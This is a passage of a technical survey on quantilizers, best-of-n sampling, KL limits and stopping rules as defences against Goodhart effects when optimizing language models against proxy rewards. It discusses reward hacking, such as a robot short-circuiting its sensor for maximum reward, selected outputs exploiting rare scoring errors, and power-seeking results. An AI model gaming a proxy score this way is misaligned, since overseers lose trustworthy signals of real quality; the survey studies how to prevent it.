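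| Rule | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Mean quantile | Mean score if scores are normal (standard deviations above the base mean) | Chance of picking from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 | 1.77 | 1.6% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.969 | 1.97 | 1.6% |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.16 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 0.920 | 1.52 | 0.6% |

The mean quantile is also the win rate against the base distribution. Best-of-n's win rate is close to the highest possible for its KL divergence, so its lead in the equal-KL comparison is expected.

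For a rare disaster, the right comparison is between a quantilizer and best-of-n with the same density ratio, and the quantilizer then gets a higher score for the same risk. But the advantage is modest, and a good approximation to the quantilizer needs perhaps ten times as many samples as the 16 that best-of-16 uses. At n = 16, many designers would reasonably choose best-of-n. The extra samples are more useful when the designer wants a strict cap and needs the highest possible score under it.

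Random choice among high scorers has also had some practical success in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-n on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates per decision. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by about eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error.

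### Hidden benefits

The guarantee is much weaker when the proxy score omits large benefits as well as harms. Carey splits the true reward into the proxy score and a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer has the best guarantee available, and its average hidden loss is at most k/q, or 10 when k = 1 and q = 0.1.

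If the hidden part can instead be as high as 2, the limit on the loss rises from 10 to 28. A base average of −1 may then combine many small hidden benefits with rare, much larger harms, and the quantilizer could discard the benefits and keep the harms.

If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, no quantilizer with q below 1 has a useful guarantee. If hidden harms are limited, either maximizing the score or copying the base distribution gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither harms nor benefits are limited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

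If half the outputs in a base distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, the two cancel on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could select exactly the harmful half and lose 100 every time. The bound on non-negative costs still holds, because the average harm, counted without the benefits, has only doubled from 50 to 100, but the bound doesn't rule out this loss. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

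*When to use quantilization* judges that fully general autonomous tasks belong in this category, since their effects can be very good or very bad. Taylor's assumption is more plausible for a limited task in which doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough. Answering a single factual question is probably such a task, because the answer can do only limited good beyond being correct.

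### The base distribution must itself be safe

Every bound above is a multiple of the base distribution's cost, so the bounds are worthless if the base distribution is dangerous. If the model produces a disaster once in a hundred outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may produce only disasters. Demski and Garrabrant compare the safe case to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely fine. They then ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error.

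The usual reply is to learn the distribution from people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes prompting a language model trained on human text with a statement that a good person is about to explain how they would accomplish some task. A typical continuation would be harmless, but the model might also write as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Jermyn warns that with more samples, the selected continuation could be one that is possible but very unlikely given the training text, such as one written as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human biologist.

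Commenters on Jermyn's post reply that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search directly for the best action, in cases where the base distribution is safe and light selection is enough for the task. Quantilizers, they say, were never meant to make generative models safer. One commenter adds that an unsafe training distribution matters more than the statistical risk added by filtering. That seems right for language models, because dividing by q raises the risk by a known and limited factor, while the estimate that "this model almost never does anything terrible" could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

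The base distribution also has to stay fixed. If the teachers in the hiring example learned about the threshold and started gaming the tests, the share of counterfeit performance in the pool would have no obvious limit.

### Many choices in a row

Quantilizing ten choices independently at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of choices 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because the density ratios multiply. Blockwise best-of-n has the same problem.

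In a small example, an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, with a uniform base distribution and a score equal to their sum. Quantilizing each choice separately at q = 1/8 puts both numbers above 0.875. Such pairs have a base probability of 1/64, so the expected cost grows by a factor of 64 if only these pairs are costly. Quantilizing the pair as a whole at the same q selects pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and no expected cost grows by more than a factor of 8. The average score is 1.667, compared with 1.875 when the choices are quantilized separately.

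Treating the whole sequence as one choice keeps the factor at 1/q, whatever the length, but weakens the optimization of each step. With ten such numbers and q = 0.1, quantilizing each number separately gives an average of 0.95, while quantilizing the whole sequence gives about 0.66.

Quantilization is also harder to carry out in practice when actions can't be undone. A language model can draft a hundred complete answers and discard 99, but an agent that sends emails or places orders would have to try out its plans in a simulation first.

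The danger of quantilizing choices separately depends on how their harms combine. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice, quantilizing each one separately multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. This applies when many unrelated users ask unrelated questions. If the base rate of disaster is one in a billion per answer and q is 0.1, the chance of any disaster in a million answers is at most 1%.

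The sum no longer holds when choices interact. Taylor's example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Another computer happens to record each decision as a 0 or a 1, and after a million decisions it runs the record as software. A policy that at most doubles the probability of each decision could still write whatever program it was set up to write, including a dangerous one.

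Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) covers finite-state decision problems in which costs add up across steps. It replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step. The resulting policy requires only the current state, not the whole history. An algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, so by that measure quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

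Repeated training can multiply the ratios in the same way. One commenter on Jermyn's post suggested feeding a model's selected outputs back into its training data, so that its typical output gradually improves. Each round makes the previous round's quantilized distribution the new base distribution. After five rounds at q = 0.1, the cap relative to the original model is 100,000. The gradual pace didn't reassure Jermyn, who thought a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

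### The temptation to lower q

Demski and Garrabrant worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The earlier example with evenly spread scores shows how this could happen. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average proxy score from 0.95 to 0.995, but it also raises the worst-case expected cost from 0.05 to 0.5. If that cost comes from rare disasters, the designers will see the improvement in every test but may not see the cost until after release.

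Choosing q from an estimate of k before looking at the results removes the temptation to adjust it later only if the estimate is good, and k is hard to estimate when most of it comes from events too rare to appear in a labelled sample. Best-of-n has the same weakness, although the compute it needs grows with n, which gives users at least one reason to stop increasing n.

### What a quantilizer might build

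A quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection in discussing agents that improve themselves or create new agents. An older version of the objection is that a satisficer, an agent that looks for any option above some standard, may build a powerful maximizer because doing so can be an excellent way to meet the standard.

MIRI replies that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is extremely rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer will almost never do it, however well the maximizer would score. The strength of this reply depends on how common such delegation is in the base distribution. A human office worker would almost never hand the world to an optimizer, but software engineers, and language models trained on their work, routinely launch optimization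 runs. The cap on the density ratio does not prevent a quantilizer based on them from doing the same.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that, under certain conditions, many kinds of decision-maker tend to choose outcomes that keep more options open, for most of the goals they could be given. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same treatment. The result covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. A uniform distribution gives no extra weight to human-like behaviour, so it provides little protection here. The result still shows that picking at random from the top outcomes is not enough on its own to prevent power-seeking.

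### The cost in capability

A quantilizer can make any output at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and this limit applies to brilliant answers as well as disasters. If the base distribution solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a million or lower to solve it at least half the time. At two in a million, it can also make any other rare output up to 500,000 times as likely. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful.

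Jermyn also thinks quantilizing takes too much computing power. It needs about 1/q samples per answer and provides log₂(1/q) bits of selection. At q = 0.01, that is 100 samples for fewer than seven bits. Making the model larger or training it for longer would probably be a better use of the computing power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less definite about safer designs in general. It says that most of the designs it discusses have not been tried in frontier systems, and that more experiments are needed to find out how much performance they lose and whether they can be made competitive.

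One of Jermyn's commenters suggests training a student model on the selected outputs, which might take less compute because the student would need only one sample per answer. But the student would only approximate the quantilizer, and a small error in imitation can produce a large density ratio on a rare output, so the guarantee would no longer hold exactly. A proponent of risk-averse AI, commenting on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is too pessimistic for single answers, where a hundred samples and a random pick are enough, but fair for agents that act over long periods.

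MIRI mentions a possible way around the trade-off, which Taylor called targeted impact. The quantilizer would need to have low impact only in a restricted domain and could have a large impact elsewhere. Jermyn could not follow the argument and thought it led to the same algorithm as before.

The capability objection is strongest for tasks far beyond the base model's abilities. If the model already gives a good answer one time in ten, q = 0.1 can be enough, and a tenfold increase in a very small risk may be acceptable. How often this happens depends on the model and task, and the theorems don't determine it.

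### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a different guarantee for agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. In some states the reward signal is wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

The measure of performance is regret, the average true reward per step that an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows the truth. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can do well, because the robot can't tell whether the shower readings or the kitchen readings are false. Even when only a few states are corrupt, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can an agent that reasons about the corruption but has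 no further information.

Their quantilizing agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to it and stays there. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach every state and remain in any of them. It also assumes that high rewards are common, in the sense that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

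If a fraction ε of the states is corrupt, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states passes the threshold, so at most ε/(1 − δ) of the candidates are corrupt. In the worst case those have no true reward, and the others have δ. The expected true reward is then at least

δ · (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √ε)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

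Randomness helps the agent only because a maximizer would go to the corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if the environment placed those states at random. They compare randomizing to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few.

What the agent randomizes over also matters. In one of their examples, a single action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one with a slightly higher observed reward. Agents that add randomness to their choice of action end up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. An agent that samples from high-reward policies also usually ends up there if most of those policies get their reward from the corrupt state. An agent that chooses at random between the two states ends up in the corrupt one half the time.

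Their general solution is to group policies by the states that supply their reward and then sample across the groups. It requires estimating the value of every policy, so they present it for theoretical purposes only. For language models, a base distribution with many phrasings of one exploit gives that exploit a large total probability, so sampling from the top answers may return the same exploit in different words.

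### Rules that aim for enough

Other proposals give the agent a goal that doesn't require maximizing. MIRI presents quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. A plain satisficer accepts any option above a fixed score. It has no base distribution to favour ordinary options, so it has no comparable limit on cost. Aspiration-based designs, which Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project has pursued since 2023, have an agent choose actions whose expected result falls within a target range. Such an agent gains nothing by overshooting the range, but it could still do harm in reaching it, for instance by removing people who might interfere.

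Capping the reward is a simpler version. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* suggests paying teachers on a pass/fail basis. Good teachers who expect to pass would have no reason to drill test technique, although bad teachers still would. The risk-averse agents discussed in Forethought's newsletter keep maximizing but value each additional gain less than the last, so they prefer a small certain gain to a gamble on a huge one. Their risk aversion doesn't limit how far their behaviour can move from a base distribution.

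## Formal results on stopping points and on when KL limits fail

The quantilizer guarantee holds for any non-negative cost, so it does not show where further optimization starts to lower the true reward. Finding that point requires an assumption about the errors in the proxy score.

If the error is independent normal noise, no stopping point is needed. When the true reward is also normal and has the same variance as the noise, half of any gain in the score is real, as the first section explained. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend the result to a bounded true reward with any distribution. The expected true reward then rises with the score at the rate

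Var(true reward, given the score) / Var(noise).

A variance is never negative, so the true reward never falls as n grows, but gains of the same size take more and more samples. In the equal-variance case, going from best-of-64 to best-of-1,000 raises the true reward by only 0.63 standard deviations.

### How the top of the ranking sets the turning point

For other kinds of error, it helps to rank the outputs by quantile u, as before, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of the outputs at that quantile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

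V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that V cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, more samples never lower V. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has a single peak, so the best n is the first one at which another sample doesn't raise V.

The peak can come early, as it does with the probe from the first section, which had an AUROC of 0.99. That probe ranked 0.5% of outputs, all of them bad, above every good one. With this probe, best-of-n returns a good output with probability 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ, which rises from 50% at n = 1 to a peak of 96% at n = 7, then falls to 73% at n = 64 and below 1% at n = 1,000.

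Best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of the ranking, so V can fall at larger n even if it is still rising at the largest n a labelled pool can test. If two scores differ only in the top 0.1% of outputs, their values of V differ by at most 1% of the reward's range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether Q eventually falls depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the other half have a true reward of 0. The table shows the share of outputs that are correct at each of three scores, under three kinds of independent noise. The power-law noise has a constant density between -1 and 1, and outside that range its density falls as 1/|x|³.

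| Noise | Correct at score 2 | Correct at score 5 | Correct at score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, density proportional to e^(−\|x\|) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law | 89% | 66% | 51% |

An incorrect output needs an error of 5 to score 5, while a correct one needs an error of only 4. Under normal noise, the larger error is 90 times rarer, so a score of 5 is strong evidence of a correct answer. Under Laplace noise, an error one point larger is always e times rarer, so the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise. Under power-law noise, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 contains almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

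*Whether or Where?* proves the general version for a bounded true reward and independent noise. As n grows, the average true reward from best-of-n approaches the highest possible value under normal noise and a plateau under Laplace noise. Under heavy-tailed noise it eventually returns to the base average, though the return can be slow. Gui, Shao and colleagues ran simulations with n up to 512 and Student-t noise, whose tail probability falls as a power of the error. True reward peaked and then declined in all 24 combinations with powers between 2.5 and 6, and a stronger correlation between score and reward made the decline later and milder. With a power of 30, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

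El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds a benign case. When goal and error are jointly normal, the correlation between score and goal disappears among the highest scorers, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. A weak correlation among top scorers is therefore not enough reason to stop optimizing.

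### Errors that depend on the true reward

Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails offer much less protection without it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy matches it exactly, except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the proxy has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. But about one draw in two million is a mediocre output with an error large enough to push its score above 10, while fewer than one in 10²³ is an excellent output that scores that high. The expected true reward never rises above 1, however strict the selection.

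Gui, Shao and colleagues find a worse outcome when the noise is normal but its size varies with the true reward. Best-of-n then converges to the level of true reward with the noisiest scores, even if that level is below the base average. In their simulations, the true reward fell up to 1.94 standard deviations below its peak. In one failing case, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

For questions with a right answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with a higher mean μ for correct answers but a larger standard deviation σ for incorrect ones. The means matter most at small n and the standard deviations at large n. The best incorrect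 answer catches up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2·(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations still differ by 0.5, n* is about 3,000. The formula is very sensitive to errors in its inputs. In the second case, measuring the difference in standard deviations as 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises n* to about 270,000.

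Yano and colleagues nevertheless turn it into a stopping rule that needs no labels. As scores arrive, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it stops if the lower group has the larger standard deviation and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With a reward model that often led best-of-n to wrong answers, the rule improved accuracy and saved samples on the problems where more sampling hurt. It didn't raise accuracy on the other problems. The rule assumes that incorrect answers score lower on average, which it can't check without labels.

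### What a KL limit allows when errors are heavy-tailed

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can reach any mean score within any KL limit, however small. To reach a mean of c, they choose a high threshold t and move a probability of c/t onto the outputs that score above t, which then contribute at least c to the mean.

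Suppose the probability of scoring above t is t⁻² for every t above 1. One output in 10¹² scores above a million. A new policy gives those outputs a total probability of 0.001 and scales everything else down to match. Its mean score is at least 0.001 · 10⁶ = 1,000, and actually about 2,000, because the outputs above t average 2t. The base mean is 2. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats,

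about a twentieth of what it costs to move a yes-or-no answer from 50/50 to 90/10. A higher threshold is cheaper still. With t = 10⁹, a millionth of the probability is enough for the same mean score, and the divergence is about 0.00003 nats.

The new policy behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time, so the true reward hardly changes. If the true reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh's bound limits its rise to 0.2 standard deviations at 0.0197 nats and to 0.007 standard deviations at the higher threshold. The score can grow without limit while the true reward stays at its base level.

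A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Even with β = 1,000, the first policy's penalty is only 20, while its gain is about 2,000. The usual formula for the best penalized policy, which multiplies base probabilities by e^(score/β), also fails because the average of that factor is infinite for a heavy-tailed score.

A cap on the density ratio does prevent this failure. The construction makes outputs that score above a million 10⁹ times as likely as before. Under a cap of 100, which applies to both best-of-100 sampling and a quantilizer with q = 0.01, their total probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The highest mean score possible under that cap is 20, which a quantilizer reaches by sampling only from outputs that score above 10.

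The cap limits the damage, but it doesn't make an extreme score better evidence of a high true reward. Kwa and colleagues also study selection above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base average as the threshold rises. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ for the true reward and t⁻² for the error. The probability of exceeding 100 is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the true reward and one in 10,000 for the error, so nearly all scores above 100 come from errors. A quantilizer with a very small q would gain almost nothing. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true reward without limit.

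These theorems prove that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but training might not find them. An output with a base probability of 10⁻¹² will probably not appear in a billion samples, although training could reach it through outputs with intermediate scores. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty, and that the true reward might grow as well. They worry more about a fixed KL limit, because a policy that has reached it can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme, giving up some ordinary quality to stay within the limit.

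Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed, though its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Gao and colleagues observed true reward falling under optimization, which Kwa and colleagues think most likely happened because the errors depend on the true reward.

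Bounding the score blocks the construction. A probe's score is a probability and can't exceed 1, so moving a thousandth of the probability mass can raise the mean score by at most 0.001. Bounding doesn't help best-of-n, which uses only the ranks of the scores. Bounding can also introduce an error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

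### A stopping rule based on an angle

A KL limit does not depend on how closely the proxy score matches the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that does. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each action.

A policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the policies whose occupancy measures lie furthest in that direction earn the most. The achievable occupancy measures fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners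 correspond to policies that never randomize.

The mismatch between the proxy and the true reward is the angle θ between their directions, after removing any component that no policy can affect. If θ is zero, both rank all policies identically.

Steepest ascent starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is 60°, each unit of distance raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. This first stretch raises the true reward whenever θ is below 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to turn. Suppose it turns 40° from the proxy's direction. The proxy reward still rises, by cos 40° ≈ 0.77 per unit of distance. But the path may now be as much as 100° from the true reward's direction, and at that angle the true reward changes by cos 100° ≈ −0.17 per unit, so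 it may fall.

The rule is to stop before the first step on which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector).

With a proxy vector of length 1 and θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87, and the agent stops at the face. If the designers know that θ is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent continues. The true reward's direction is then at most 70° from the path, so the true reward still rises.

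Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, so the risk that true reward will start to fall grows as training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on such a path, their stopping rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward across all true rewards of a given size within an angle θ of the proxy. The rule also keeps true reward from falling in all of these cases. On a less regular path, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a fall. If the actual angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

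Because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward could fall, it often stops while the actual one is still rising. When both reward vectors have length 1, the policy falls short of the best achievable true reward by at most

(diameter of the polytope) − (distance moved from the start) · cos θ.

With a diameter of 10 and a distance of 6, the shortfall could be as large as 7 for θ = 60° and 4.8 for θ = 30°.

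Karwowski and colleagues measured how often downturns occur in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at different angles to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. Given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every downturn, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random decision processes, the average loss was about 10%, but half the runs lost almost nothing.

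The figure of 19.3% depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often true reward will fall during a language model's training. The reward lost by stopping early is probably the more useful finding. Even when the angle is known exactly, protecting against every possible true reward means giving up a lot of reward, and in four cases out of five the true reward would not have fallen anyway. The stopping rule makes sense when a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

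The angle θ is also difficult to estimate for a language model. If we treat a complete answer as a single action, cos θ is the correlation between proxy score and true reward across all possible answers, weighted equally. Nearly all of those answers are gibberish that the model would rarely produce, so we can't calculate θ directly from a correlation measured on the model's own outputs.

### Regret bounds for best-of-n

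Another set of results is based on the proxy score's error on outputs drawn from the base distribution. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) define ε² as the average squared difference between proxy score and true reward on these outputs, which designers can estimate from ordinary labelled samples. Regret is the expected true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the policy in use.

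The bounds also depend on coverage, the comparison policy's average density ratio relative to the base model. For example, if the base model answers correctly 5% of the time, a policy that samples only from the model's correct answers makes each of them 20 times as likely, so the policy's coverage coefficient C is 20. A high coefficient means the base model rarely produces the answers the designers want. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that samples outputs and scores them can guarantee a regret below about ¼·√(C·ε²).

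For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound for best-of-n is, up to constant factors,

C · ln(1/ε) / n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because best-of-n can make any output up to n times as likely, so the average squared error among selected outputs can be up to n times its base value, or n·ε². With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the bound reaches its minimum of about 0.4 near n = 700. By n = 10,000 the bound has risen to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

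The second term describes a real danger. Suppose a score is exact except on a group of outputs with a combined base probability of 1%, which it overrates by 0.1. Then ε is 0.01. But best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these outputs, and it will then select one if they rank highest. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret does grow in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

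They also prove that best-of-n can't always match the best possible method, even with the ideal n. Its regret can be of order ε^(2/3) when another method could achieve order ε. At ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001. This happens because n has to be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid overrated ones.

Best-of-n does much better if the comparison policy's largest density ratio is also moderate. When n is a little above that ratio, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. Many questions with a right answer meet this condition. In the 5% example, the comparison policy samples only correct answers, in proportion to their base probabilities, so its average and largest density ratios are both 20.

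Aminian and colleagues give a regret bound for best-of-n that doesn't grow with n, using the largest error on any output instead of the average. If no score is wrong by more than e, the highest-scoring sample can't be more than 2e worse than the best sample, however many the designer draws. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a score can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong on one rare output. For probes, the average is far easier to measure, since a bound on the largest error would also have to cover unfamiliar outputs, including ones missing from the test set.

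The bound for soft best-of-n replaces the largest error with a milder average, but adds a term because soft selection doesn't always choose the top-scoring sample. Softening can therefore improve the guarantee when the score is poor, but only weakens it when the score is accurate. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, a weak reward model made ordinary best-of-n worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the damage.

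### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that separates the two jobs of n. One parameter, β, controls how far the policy may move from the base distribution, and n only determines how accurately the algorithm carries that policy out. The target policy gives each output a density ratio of

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs below the cutoff get no probability, and above it the ratio rises in a straight line.

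If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. An output that scores 0.9 becomes five times as likely, and one that scores 1 becomes ten times as likely. For any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, the density ratio can't exceed 1/β + 1, which is 51 here. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the ratio for the top score can approach e⁵⁰ if that score is very rare.

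To sample from this policy, the algorithm draws n outputs and finds the cutoff at which the formula's average over them is 1. It then goes through a batch of outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, scaled so that an output with the highest possible score is always accepted. It returns the first output it accepts, or one more draw from the base distribution if it accepts none.

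The straight line comes from penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the average density ratio instead of its average logarithm. This penalty is pessimistic in that it keeps the policy away from outputs whose scores might be badly wrong. Rare outputs contribute little to the measured error even when their scores are far off, and the penalty is large when the policy gives them a lot of probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the same penalty during training. It explains that methods without such pessimism generally need data covering every policy the optimizer might consider, while pessimistic methods need good coverage only of the policy they are compared against.

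With β set to √(ε²/C), the regret of *InferenceTimePessimism* is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the best possible guarantee. For C = 20 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.002 and the bound is about 0.045, ignoring the constant. The method needs at least on the order of 1/β samples, which is several hundred here. Extra samples beyond that don't weaken the guarantee, though true reward can still fall with n if it starts above the guaranteed level.

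Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic algorithm with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions. When they used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers reported results for its best β in each case but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suspect that right-or-wrong questions hide the algorithm's advantage, since best-of-n is already close to optimal on them when n is well chosen.

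Choosing β requires estimates of C and ε, so the algorithm still needs true-reward labels, but it makes a wrong choice of n much less dangerous. *Whether or Where?* describes a related method, Best-of-Tails, that avoids labels by estimating how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and applying more pessimism when it is heavy. But you can't tell from the scores alone whether the outputs in that tail are good. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving under a heavy-tailed score if correct answers dominate the tail.

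## Experiments that compare a proxy score with the true reward

To find where more optimization starts to do harm, researchers need both a proxy score and a true reward for the same outputs. Mapping the whole curve of true reward against optimization would take far too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better.

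They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. In most experiments they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, either by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000, or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score reached a higher peak when the proxy was larger.

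### The two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve describes the gold score R for each method, if distance from the starting model is measured as d = √KL:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·ln d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β how strongly the returns diminish. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

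To find each peak, we set the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β · exp(α/β − 1).

The worked example in the table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
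|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
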